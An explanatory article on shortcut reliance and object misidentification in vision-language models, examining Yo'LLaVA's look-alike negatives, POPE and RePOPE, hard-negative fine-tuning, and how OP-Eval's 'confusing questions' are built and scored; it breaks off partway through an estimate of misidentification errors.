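# Shortcut reliance in vision-language models and confusing questions as a test for object misidentification

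## Vision-language models, shortcuts and mistaken objects

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can caption a photograph, read a chart or identify the objects on a shelf. Users can also teach some VLMs to recognise a particular thing, such as a pet or a favourite cup, by supplying its name and a few reference images, and then ask about it in new pictures. Sometimes the model relies on a superficial feature and mistakes someone else's cup for the user's.

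A confusing question tests for this mistake by asking about a trait that only the other object has. A model that has picked the wrong object will name that trait. But a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because a model can also give one without mixing up the objects.

### How a VLM answers a question about a picture

Most current VLMs connect an image encoder to a large language model through a small network. Qwen (2025) describes this layout for its Qwen3-VL models, and Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives a textbook account of the steps.

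The encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then updates each vector using the others, so that it also carries some information about the area around its square. The connecting network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same form as those the language model uses for pieces of text. In Qwen3-VL, each visual token condenses the vectors from a two-by-two block of neighbouring squares.

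Next, the language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. From that sequence, as *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) sets out, it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before. It adds the new piece to the sequence and predicts again. Write v for the visual tokens, x for the question and y₁ to yₙ for the pieces of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

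p(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) × p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The model outputs a likely continuation, often by choosing the most probable token at each step. For a multiple-choice question, the answer can depend only on which option letter is most probable as the first token.

This formula does not require the model to identify an object before describing its traits. The model only has to produce probable text, and that probability depends on both v and x. How the model processes the visual tokens is also less clear than the three-part picture suggests. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) split the vectors inside several VLMs into axes and measured the share that respond selectively to objects. This share fell from the early layers of the language model to the middle ones. In the deeper layers, it rose again in the Gemma and LLaVA model families but stayed low in Qwen.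 The fall does not prove that the model lost the information, which may just have spread over many axes.

*Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that information about a particular place in the image diffuses as visual tokens mix with text tokens, and that the link between a token and its image region often disappears. Part of its evidence is an earlier finding that VLMs perform as well with half of their visual tokens removed. That finding offers limited support, because neighbouring patches repeat much of each other's content, and this redundancy alone could explain the result.

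### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar data by relying on a feature that does not define the thing asked about. It fails when the feature and the thing no longer occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separate failures under this name. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows well on pasture but misses them on a beach. Cows in the training photographs mostly stood on grass, so the classifier used grass as a sign of "cow".

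They also demonstrated a shortcut in a toy case, training a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new images well when they followed the same pattern. When the experimenters broke the pattern, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. No test with the old pattern could have revealed this, because a rule based on shape and a rule based on location give identical answers there. Exposing a shortcut takes an example on which the two rules give different answers, and a confusing question is an attempt to construct one.

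Models can also take shortcuts that rely on the text alone. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" A language model can give a good estimate without the image because its training text includes the usual dimensions of refrigerators.

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, divide shortcuts in tests of VLMs into two kinds. A statistical shortcut comes from things that occur together in the data. If two objects usually appear in the same photographs, a model can infer one from the other. Brown and colleagues examined a set of questions about which of two objects is nearer. Books came up in 64 of them and were the right answer 60 times, while a bookcase came up in 42 and was never right, so a model that had learned this pattern could usually answer correctly by choosing books. A semantic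 shortcut comes from the meaning of the inputs, typically from wording that reveals the answer, and a reader can spot it from a single question. The refrigerator example fits this second kind best, although Brown and colleagues call it a knowledge-based shortcut because pretraining makes it possible.

A model can answer questions without the images by using patterns in the test's text or by using what it already knows, and these two shortcuts call for different checks. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only language model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers, then tested it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding whose questions follow templates, the training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, which means that the test's text contains many patterns a model can learn. On MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, the score barely changed. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI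 model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably from what it already knew.

Zhou and colleagues regard semantic shortcuts as the main danger for VLMs, since developers usually test these models on benchmarks they have not trained them on. They may underestimate statistical shortcuts, because a model can evidently learn a test's regularities from similar data without seeing the test itself. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score on the real test rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

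In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the questions from 18 widely used benchmarks without the images. The models still got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Lucky guesses account for some of these correct answers, but the team discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because they were too easy to answer from text alone.

Questions with no valid answer, a group that includes confusing questions, have a version of the same problem. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate answerable from unanswerable items in several benchmarks, using only the question text. On two parts of the MM-UPD benchmark, the classifiers were perfect or almost perfect, because the benchmark's makers had produced the unanswerable items by deleting options or filling in standard templates. A model could do well on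 those items by recognising the phrasing, without checking the picture.

### Object hallucination and the POPE test

Object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the image, is the most studied error of VLMs and is closely related to object misidentification. Researchers at first measured it by having a model caption an image and counting the objects in the caption that the image did not contain. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found this measure unstable. For LLaVA, an early open VLM, the share of hallucinated objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the request changed from "a short caption" to "a brief description".

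Their replacement, POPE, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. The test has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any object that the photograph does not contain.
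- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often occur together with what the photograph does contain.

The adversarial version tests for a statistical shortcut. A model that has learned that keyboards go with laptops may report a keyboard when the image shows only a laptop. Consistent with this, the accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the study, fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Three of the others answered "yes" to more than 95% of all questions. Since "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, they scored near 50%, which reflects their bias toward "yes" more than their ability to recognize objects.

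POPE is now mainly of historical interest. Its labels came from MSCOCO, and Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck them for *RePOPE*. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous; of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from the original annotators mistaking an object for a similar or related one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, or a mouse with a keyboard for a laptop. Researchers now look for this same mistake in models, but POPE penalised models for avoiding it. Correcting the labels moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth among 17 models on the benchmark's main score, averaged over its three versions.

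Researchers have begun to use the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) adopted them for the MSCOCO part of POPE, whose full set has 27,000 questions from three image sources. However, the top scores leave little room for improvement. With the corrected labels, the best system tested in *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reached 96.8% on the random version, 94.7% on the popular one and 93.7% on the adversarial one.

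A high score on POPE also doesn't show that a model avoids mistaking one object for another. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a kind of object is present, but not whether it can tell which of two objects in the image a name refers to. A model that describes the wrong cup has not invented a cup, so POPE doesn't test for that error. *H-POPE* (2024) comes closer to testing for it by adding questions about attributes. One set of its false attributes is drawn from other objects in the same image, so a model that recognizes the attributes but assigns them to the wrong objects will answer incorrectly.

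### The doll and the earphone box

*Online-PVLM* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example picture from its own test that shows a pink doll beside a SONY earphone box. The model has received reference images of the doll under the name "sks", a string that gives no hint of what to look for. The doll is the target concept, the particular object or person that a question names. The box is the decoy, another object in the picture that a model may mistake for the target.

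The question is "What is the brand of the sks?", and the options are SONY, HUAWEI, SAMSUNG and none of the above. It is a confusing question because only the decoy, a box, has a brand. The sks is a doll with no brand, so "none of the above" is correct. An ordinary question about the doll's shape or colour would be easier to get right by luck or from context, whereas a model that mistakes the box for the doll here will answer with the box's brand.

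Bai and colleagues read the answer "SONY" in just this way. They say that many VLMs tend strongly to misinterpret other objects as the target because the models rely on superficial features. But at least four routes lead to the same answer:

1. The model takes the box for the doll, which is misidentification, and reports the box's brand correctly.
2. The model finds the doll but attaches the box's brand to it, which is a binding error.
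3. The model accepts the question's false premise, that the doll must have a brand, and supplies the one brand name in view.
4. The model avoids "none of the above" as a choice and settles for the most plausible option that remains.

Only the first route is the failure that Bai and colleagues describe. On the third, the model may have correctly identified which object is the doll, or it may not have used the reference images, since the word "brand" and a visible logo already make "SONY" a probable continuation. That would still be a shortcut, but one based on the question's wording rather than the doll's appearance. Because every route produces the answer "SONY", telling them apart requires further questions about the same picture.

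## Teaching a model one particular object: the Yo'LLaVA experiments

Before a model can answer a question about the doll called "sks", it has to learn which object the name refers to. *Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the earliest methods for teaching this to a VLM. Newer models have long since surpassed its scores, but the paper describes two shortcuts that a model can learn instead of the object, and later methods still use its main remedy.

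### How the model learns a new name

The method starts with the LLaVA-1.5-13B model and about five photos of the subject, which can be a person, a pet or a thing. A user could describe the subject in words, such as "a yellow-white plush shaped like a dog", but that description also fits many other toys. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replace it with 16 learned tokens. Every prompt about the subject includes a sentence of the form

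sks is t₁ t₂ … t₁₆.

Like a visual token, each t is a vector that doesn't stand for any word. Training adjusts its numbers until the model gives the right answers about the subject.

The name "sks" is new to the vocabulary too. It gets its own input vector, and its own column in the matrix that scores every possible next token so that the model can write the name. With a vocabulary of N tokens and internal vectors of C numbers, the matrix grows from C × N to C × (N + 1). Training changes only the 17 input vectors and this column. The image encoder, the connecting network and the rest of the language model stay frozen.

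Freezing protects the model's existing abilities, and accuracy on each version of the POPE test fell by only about one point. But it also limits what the model can learn. The encoder still turns a photo into the same vectors, so the new tokens can only use distinctions already present in those vectors. If the encoder produces almost identical vectors for two plush dogs, 16 tokens will do little to separate them.

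The training examples come in two kinds. Recognition examples pair a photo with a yes/no question such as "Is sks in this photo?" Conversation examples pair ten basic questions about the subject's appearance, such as its colour, shape and material, with answers generated by the original LLaVA from the subject's photos. Nguyen and colleagues leave the photo out of the conversation examples. If it were included, the model could get the colour from the photo instead of storing it in the 16 tokens.

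### Two wrong rules and the look-alike remedy

If all the recognition photos showed the subject, a model could get every training question right by always answering "yes". Nguyen and colleagues call this an undesirable shortcut. To prevent it, they add 100 random pictures from LAION, a huge collection of web images, with "no" as the answer.

A model trained with random pictures as negatives can learn another wrong rule. If sks is a yellow plush dog and the negatives show streets, meals and people, "yellow stuffed animal" separates the two groups perfectly. A model that learns this rule will identify every yellow plush toy as sks.

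The remedy is to add hard negatives, which are images that resemble the subject but don't show it. Nguyen and colleagues find them with CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images get similar vectors. For each training photo, they search LAION for the images with the closest vectors and label those images as not showing the subject. This adds about 100 look-alikes to the 100 random negatives.

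*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) explains how negative images can narrow down the definition of a new concept. V(I) is the set of visual attributes in an image I. After one positive image I⁺, any non-empty set of attributes h ⊆ V(I⁺) could define the concept. A negative image I⁻ rules out every h ⊆ V(I⁻), because a concept defined by that h would also be present in the negative. A photo of a street shares no attributes with the plush dog, so it rules out no definitions. A yellow plush duck rules out "yellow", "plush" and "yellow and plush". The more attributes a negative shares with the target, the more wrong definitions it rules out, at least for a learner that reasons this way.

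Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect by adding the training data in stages:

| Training data | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 0.500 |
| Recognition examples | 0.707 |
| Recognition and conversation examples | 0.754 |
| The same, plus retrieved look-alikes | 0.914 |

The look-alikes added 0.160, but they also doubled the number of negatives from about 100 to about 200, and the experiment had no comparison with 200 random negatives. It also had no model trained on positives alone, so it doesn't show how often the "always yes" rule appears.

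### What the recognition score measures

The test covers 40 subjects: ten people, five pets, five landmarks, fifteen objects and five fictional characters. Each has five to ten test photos. For a given subject, the model should answer "yes" to that subject's photos and "no" to everyone else's. Nguyen and colleagues count 333 positive and 13,320 negative pairs. (Their description implies 333 × 39 = 12,987 negatives. Since 13,320 is 333 × 40, the figure probably counts all pairs.)

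With so many negatives, plain accuracy would be useless, because a model that always said "no" would score more than 97%. The weighted score gives both groups equal influence:

weighted accuracy = ½ × accuracy on positives + ½ × accuracy on negatives.

A model that always gives the same answer now scores 0.500. The original LLaVA answered "no" every time. In the main experiment, the trained model scored 0.949 on positives and 0.898 on negatives, for a weighted accuracy of 0.924. It still answered "yes" to about one in ten photos of something other than its subject.

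Most of those photos are not look-alikes. The negatives for a mug include pagodas, cats and people. By the category counts, only 23% of pairs of different subjects share a category, and the "objects" category includes both mugs and plush toys. There are a few close matches, such as two plush dogs and two animal-shaped mugs. Das, Talon and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of this dataset and a similar one in *Training-Free Personalization via Retrieval and Reasoning on Fingerprints*. They write that the objects often have highly distinctive traits, such as the pink and orange coloring of a pair of sports shoes, and that the photos are well posed and well lit. Their own dataset, PerVA, has 329 concepts in 21 everyday categories, with several similar items in each.

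The make-up of the test also casts doubt on the plush-toy explanation for the ablation. If the subjects had equal numbers of photos, a model that always recognised its subject, accepted every photo from the same category and rejected all the rest would get about 77% of the negatives right, for a weighted accuracy of about 0.88. The model trained without look-alikes scored only 0.754, so it must also have missed its own subject or accepted things that look nothing like it. The retrieved images, or just the larger number of negatives, therefore corrected other errors besides the acceptance of look-alikes. How well the final model rejects a true look-alike remains unknown.

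One of the failures that Nguyen and colleagues show does suggest reliance on superficial features. The trained model mistook another woman for a person called T, and cited her shirt, glasses and necklace and a star in her hair, most of which anyone could put on. This is weak evidence, though, since a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer.

Later work tests look-alikes more directly. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026) still trains on about 100 retrieved look-alikes per concept, but also tests each concept on ten more. The same CLIP search supplies both sets, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with the kind of image that CLIP returns. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models With In-context Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that its method can still confuse similar concepts when a model has learned several of them.

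### Why ordinary questions do not test identification

Nguyen and colleagues also wrote 571 questions with two options each. Of these, 171 include a photo of the subject, and the other 400 are about its appearance but have no photo.

| Model | Questions with a photo | Questions without a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, told nothing about the subject | 0.899 | 0.659 |
| Yo'LLaVA | 0.929 | 0.883 |

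LLaVA scored 0.899 on the questions with a photo without having learned what the names referred to. One of these questions asks whether a dog called "bo" is sitting on hardwood or carpet. If the photo shows only one dog, the model can answer by looking at the floor under it. Kim, Lhim and Park (2026) note in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* that existing benchmarks often use images containing only the target, and they give *Yo'LLaVA* as an example. In their own cluttered scenes, Yo'LLaVA answered 28.7% of the spatial questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

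Learning the subject therefore improved the score on photo questions by only 0.030, about five questions out of 171. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the reason, which also led them to leave the photos out of the conversation training. The gain on questions without a photo was much larger, at 0.224, so the tokens do store something about the subject. But a model can store the fact that bo is an orange Shiba Inu and still pick the wrong dog in a picture of two dogs.

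A question about a picture tests identification only if the picture contains another candidate that would give a different answer. For example, "What colour is the dog?" works if there are two dogs of different colours, but not if both are brown.

### Does look-alike training teach the distinguishing features?

A higher recognition score after training on look-alikes could mean that the model has learned what distinguishes the target. It could also mean that the model answers "no" more often or has had more training.

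*Concept-as-Tree* (An, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) varied the negative examples used in the Yo'LLaVA method. Random negatives mainly improved recognition, while look-alikes mainly improved conversation about the subject. Recognition dropped sharply when look-alikes were the only negatives. Adding more retrieved images did not consistently help, and too much variety among the look-alikes made results worse.

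These findings seem to conflict with the 0.160 gain in recognition that Nguyen and colleagues reported. Both can be right, because Nguyen and colleagues added look-alikes to a set that already had random negatives. A model whose only negatives are yellow plush toys never learns to reject a pagoda, and the test includes many pagodas and other unrelated things. An and colleagues suspect that image search also returns poor negatives. CLIP similarity can come from a shared background as easily as from a similar object, so some "look-alikes" may not resemble the object.

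Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, ran a better-controlled comparison. Their dataset, TWIN, has 561,000 pairs of images of household objects, and the model must say whether both images show the same physical object. CLIP shortlisted the look-alike negatives, and people made the final choice. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. To compare the two kinds of negatives, they trained on 250,000 pairs with either look-alike or random negatives, keeping the amount of training the same.

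Average accuracy on six test sets was 53.0% before training, 58.6% after training with random negatives and 63.1% after training with look-alikes. The two kinds of training differed most on new household objects, where random negatives raised accuracy from 50.1% to 51.1% and look-alikes raised it to 65.3%. Look-alikes also did better on artworks and on a mixed set of animals and plants, which the model had not trained on. Random negatives did better on landmarks, by 3.0 points, and on birds, by 1.6 points.

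This is the best evidence here that training on look-alikes can help a model see finer differences. Marsili and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the image encoder's output, and their accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose from 75.0% to 79.1% after training on the full dataset, which suggests that the visual features themselves changed. Yo'LLaVA can't get this benefit because it freezes the encoder and has about 100 look-alikes per subject rather than hundreds of thousands of pairs. TWIN also doesn't test whether a model can find a named object among others in one picture.

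### A controlled study of hard-negative fine-tuning

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) examined a related kind of training with more controls than is usual. Its hard negatives are wrong answers about a single image rather than pictures of similar objects. For example, if the right answer is "left of", a near negative is "right of" and a far one is "above". The results therefore apply only indirectly to Yo'LLaVA, but they show how a gain from hard negatives can be misleading.

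Chodavarapu built CompHall, a set of 2,860 questions about spatial relations, attributes, counts, and parts and wholes, each with one right answer and two hard negatives. Let s⁺ be the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the right answer, and s₁⁻ and s₂⁻ the same for the two wrong ones. Training minimises

L = −s⁺ + 0.5 × L_contrast + 0.3 × L_rank,

where

L_contrast = ½ × [max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + s₁⁻) + max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + s₂⁻)]

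L_rank = −log[exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + exp(s₂⁻))].

The first term, −s⁺, trains the model on right answers in the usual way. L_contrast penalises the model unless the right answer scores at least 0.5 higher than each wrong one, and L_rank shifts probability from the wrong answers to the right one.

Chodavarapu trained three models this way, with three runs each, and tested them on CompHall and on the spatial questions of CV-Bench, an independent benchmark. Each CV-Bench question was asked with its two options in both orders. Further runs used only the spatial training questions or only the other types.

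| Model | CompHall accuracy, before and after | CV-Bench gain, all question types | CV-Bench gain, spatial training only | CV-Bench gain, other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | +3.2 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | +23.1 | +24.3 | +3.3 |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% → 52.6% | +6.0 | +4.9 | +2.3 |

All three models improved on CV-Bench, mostly because of the spatial training questions. LLaVA-NeXT's improvement went beyond memorised words, since it still made about two-thirds of the full gain on "above" and "below" when the only correct answers in training were "left" and "right". But the skill transferred little to true/false statements about spatial relations, where only LLaVA-NeXT improved, by about three points at most.

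Training raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on CompHall's spatial questions from 41.2% to 47.3% with the real photo, and from 32.4% to 48.0% with a plain gray image in its place. After training, the photo no longer helped, so the model had learned to answer from the text, and its higher accuracy with the photo is not evidence of better vision.

The hard negatives may have contributed nothing. In single runs with LLaVA-1.5, training on right answers alone gave 51.3% on CompHall, and the full formula gave 51.5%. Training also brought back a mild form of the "always yes" rule. On POPE's adversarial version, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers rose from 43.0% to 61.7%, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Training on right answers alone had almost the same effect, which suggests that the hard negatives did not cause it.

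An earlier version of the training code had a bug. About 97% of the positions it scored were placeholders for the image, not parts of an answer. The bug barely changed overall accuracy on CompHall, so that score did not reveal it, but LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy on CV-Bench fell from 63.1% to 12.6%.

### Telling the model what it might confuse

An option that takes fewer resources is to leave the model as it is and change the prompt. He, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated robot arm in *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation*. In their system, one program divides the scene into objects, a VLM decides which one the instruction refers to, and generated code then moves the arm. In one task they analysed by hand, wrong recognition caused about 60% of the failures. Often the model had chosen the second-best match.

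He and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning. But a model that examined everything carefully and could not detect the difference would also pick the second-best match, so the error pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

Their method, CAICL, uses two prompts. The first asks the model which images it could most easily confuse, why, and which details separate them. The second includes those answers and asks the model to choose the best match and justify the choice. He and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 12 tasks from VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, at three levels of novelty. The table gives average success rates:

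| Method | New placements | New combinations | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICL | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| VIMA, a model trained for robot tasks | 81.6% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| The same system with a plain VLM prompt | 81.2% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| The same system with CLIP matching | 77.0% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| RT-2, a robot control model | 72.8% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| CaP, which writes robot code from instructions | 71.2% | 70.0% | 69.8% |

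Four other baselines, Gato, Flamingo, VisProg and a GPT-style action model, stayed below 60%. CAICL gained between 4.3 and 4.7 points over the plain prompt, which is the comparison that matters because everything else in the system is the same. He and colleagues write that CAICL did better on all 12 tasks, but in their results it was slightly behind on one task with new placements, at 91.6% against 92.2%. On the task they had analysed by hand, success rose from 84.1% to 92.2%.

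The experiment doesn't show that naming the confusable features caused the result, because CAICL also gives the model an extra step and more text to reason with. He and colleagues did not test a two-step prompt that makes no mention of confusion.

Ogata and colleagues offer some evidence on both explanations. They showed models one example of an invented animal, defined by a single shape, texture or pattern, and several negative examples, then asked whether new images showed the same concept. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 without help, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.886 when the prompt said that a single shape, texture or pattern was decisive. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 0.748 to 0.904. So even strong recent models do much better when told which kinds of feature to consider. Most of the open models stayed near chance with the hint.

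In CAICL, though, the model has to find those features itself. Ogata and colleagues tried something similar using three separate calls, in which the model lists candidate features, removes those that the negatives share, and applies the rest. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 0.551 to 0.693 with no hint about the kinds of feature, while asking the model to reason the same way in a single call raised it only to 0.595. Splitting the task into steps may therefore account for part of CAICL's gain.

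## The Confusion VQA test: questions whose details fit another object

The question about the doll and the earphone box comes from Confusion VQA, part of the OP-Eval benchmark. Bai and colleagues published OP-Eval in November 2025 with Online-PVLM, a model that learns a new object from reference images without retraining.

### What OP-Eval contains

OP-Eval covers 1,292 concepts, each a specific object or person, with about 3,000 images and 30,000 items. Bai and colleagues took the material from three earlier datasets, including the one behind Yo'LLaVA, and removed blurred and artificially composed pictures. Two annotators and GPT-4o then sorted the images into six groups by how prominent the target is, from images where it is the only subject to images where it is absent or only in the background. The clearest images of each concept became its reference images, and the rest became test images.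 The test images are therefore more cluttered, which suits confusing questions because they require a decoy in the scene.

Identification accuracy depends heavily on the reference images. In a side experiment with test images of medium difficulty, accuracy was 75.21% with clear reference images and 12.64% with cluttered ones. Guessing would give 50% if half the right answers were "yes", so the lower figure probably reflects an unbalanced set of questions as well as poor recognition. Still, a model can fail because it can't tell which object the reference images are meant to show.

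OP-Eval has three tasks:

- **Identification:** whether the target is in a picture. The pictures without it come from a web image search.
- **Captioning:** a description of a picture that uses the target's name.
- **Question answering:** text questions about the target's basic details, ordinary visual questions about a test picture, and confusing questions.

The question-answering task has more than 11,000 items, but Bai and colleagues don't say how many of them are confusing questions.

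They added the confusing questions because they observed that many VLMs take other objects for the target. Their evidence for this is thin. On identification with one concept at a time, LLaVA scored 28.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 37.3%, Llama 3.2-V 42.7% and InternVL2.5 57.9%. These scores are poor, but accuracy combines two opposite errors: taking something else for the target (a wrong "yes") and missing the target (a wrong "no"). In the Yo'LLaVA experiments, the original LLaVA made only the second kind of error.

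Bai and colleagues also show pictures for which models accept a look-alike, choose the wrong object from several, or swap two named concepts. These examples show that models misidentify objects, but not how often. None of the experiments tests the explanation that superficial features cause these errors.

### How a confusing question is made

The target goes by the name "sks" throughout. As *PLVM* (2025) notes, DreamBooth, a method for teaching image generators a new subject, used the same string as a trigger word. Bai and colleagues produce each confusing question in four steps:

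1. GPT-4o receives the reference images and describes the target in up to 200 words.
2. GPT-4o receives a test picture as well, and describes the other objects in up to 300 words. It gives their positions relative to the target and basic attributes such as shape, size and colour.
3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 receives the images and both descriptions, and writes a misleading multiple-choice question. Its instructions require every option to be wrong except "none of the above".
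4. Two human annotators check the question.

The second step requires the ability that the test is supposed to measure, because GPT-4o must find the target before it can describe "the other objects". If it mistook the box for the doll, it would list the doll among the other objects, and o1 might then write a question about the doll's own traits, with the true answer among the options marked wrong. Since o1 also sees the pictures and people check the result, many such errors should be caught, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many questions the annotators rejected. They say they checked the annotations for close agreement with the output of language models, which is a strange standard for questions designed to make models fail.

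The prompt for o1 contains three sample questions, and they test different things.

The question "What is the main color of the object in front of the SKS?" is misleading because nothing is in front of the target. A model can locate the target and still fail by naming the colour of something nearby, so the question mainly tests whether the model accepts a false premise.

The location question "On which side of the sks can you find the object containing red?" is misleading because the sks, the target, is itself the red object. If the target stands to the right of a blue decoy, a model that mistakes the decoy for the target will find a red object to its right and answer "right". This sample comes closest to a test of identification because nothing in the wording points to the decoy. However, a model that guesses a side will also often answer "right".

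"What kind of kitchen item is the SKS?" is misleading because it puts the target in the wrong category. If the scene contains only one kitchen item, the question nearly identifies the decoy. The question about the doll's brand works the same way.

Bai and colleagues define Confusion VQA as asking about features unique to a different object. The sample question about category fits that definition, but the one about a missing neighbour doesn't, because no object has the position it describes. A single score for all these questions mixes identification errors with other kinds of error.

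### The doll question, option by option

The question asks for the doll's brand. Its four options are not equally informative about the model that chooses them.

**SONY** is the brand on the decoy. A model may choose this answer because it mistakes the box for the doll, or for any of the three other reasons described earlier.

The answers "HUAWEI" and "SAMSUNG" match nothing in the picture. A model that mistook the box for the doll would normally read "SONY" from the box, so these wrong answers suggest a guess or a misread logo and are poor evidence of misidentification.

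**None of the above** is the right answer. It would still be right if the doll had a maker's label, as long as the maker wasn't one of the three companies. But a model could also choose it after mistaking the box for the doll and failing to read the logo, or because it tends to pick that option whatever the question.

Accuracy counts SONY, HUAWEI and SAMSUNG as equally wrong. It would be more informative to compare the share of answers that name the decoy's trait with the average share for the other two wrong options. If the model were only guessing, the shares would be about equal. A much larger share for the decoy's trait would show that the model favors it, although the visible logo could cause this without any misidentification. Bai and colleagues report only accuracy, so readers can't make this comparison from their results.

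The example also fits poorly with the claim about superficial features. A pink doll and an earphone box look very different, so a model is unlikely to confuse them because of their appearance. The word "brand" is a more plausible cause of the confusion. The mismatch is probably a side effect of the method, since a confusing question needs a trait that the decoy has and the target lacks, and such traits are easiest to find when the two objects are very different.

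### The ten-concept experiment

To see whether confusing questions are harder, Bai and colleagues sampled visual questions for ten concepts and tested a model on them with and without the reference images. The guessing rates in the table are based on two options for ordinary questions, as the prompt for those questions specifies, and four for confusing questions, as in the doll example.

| Questions | With reference images | Without reference images | Difference | Guessing |
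|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.11% | 80.00% | 15.11 points | 50% |
| Confusing | 57.66% | 20.18% | 37.48 points | 25% |

The experiment is small and hard to repeat. It covers only ten of the benchmark's 1,292 concepts, and Bai and colleagues describe the model only as a conventional VQA model and don't give the number of questions. If there were 100 confusing questions, the margin of error around 57.66% would be about 10 points, so the 37-point gap between ordinary and confusing questions is probably real for these concepts. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would be as large for the other 1,282.

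Part of the contrast comes from the number of options. A common correction for guessing is

adjusted score = (a − g) / (1 − g),

where a is the accuracy and g is the guessing rate. An adjusted score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect. With the reference images, the adjusted scores are 0.90 for ordinary questions and 0.44 for confusing ones. Without them, they are 0.60 and −0.06. The reference images therefore raise the adjusted score by 0.30 on ordinary questions and by 0.50 on confusing ones. Confusing questions still depend more on the reference images, but by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 2.5 before the correction. The correction assumes that a model without knowledge picks evenly among the options, which is doubtful when one option matches a logo in the picture.

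#### Without the reference images

The 80.00% on ordinary questions has the same explanation as the original LLaVA's 0.899 on Yo'LLaVA's photo questions. A model can often answer correctly from the picture and the question's wording, even without information about what the name refers to.

The low score on confusing questions, 20.18%, is no sign of a faulty shortcut, because a model that answers them wrongly can be drawing a reasonable conclusion from the question. Suppose a person who has never heard of an "sks" sees a doll beside a SONY box and has to name the brand of the sks. The person would sensibly guess that "sks" means the box, since nothing else in view has a brand, and answer "SONY". The correct answer is "None of the above", but the person would need to see the reference images to know that.

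This condition is still useful as a control because it indicates how strongly the wording and the picture together lead the model away from the right answer. Adding the reference images raised accuracy by 37 points, so the model made considerable use of them.

#### With the reference images

Even with the reference images, the model got 42% of the confusing questions wrong. The ordinary questions allow a rough estimate of how many of these errors come from misidentification.

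Some ordinary questions require the model to know which object is the target. Bai and colleagues give a sample in their prompt, which asks whether the sks is the object on the left or on the right. Let f be the share of such questions. Assume that without the reference images the model guesses on them and gets 50% right, and that it answers all the others correctly. Then

0.80 = (1 − f) + 0.5f,

so f = 0.4. With the reference images, let p be the model's accuracy on the questions that need them. Then

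0.9511 = 0.6 + 0.4p,

so p is about 0.88. If the model also makes some mistakes on the other questions, p comes out higher.

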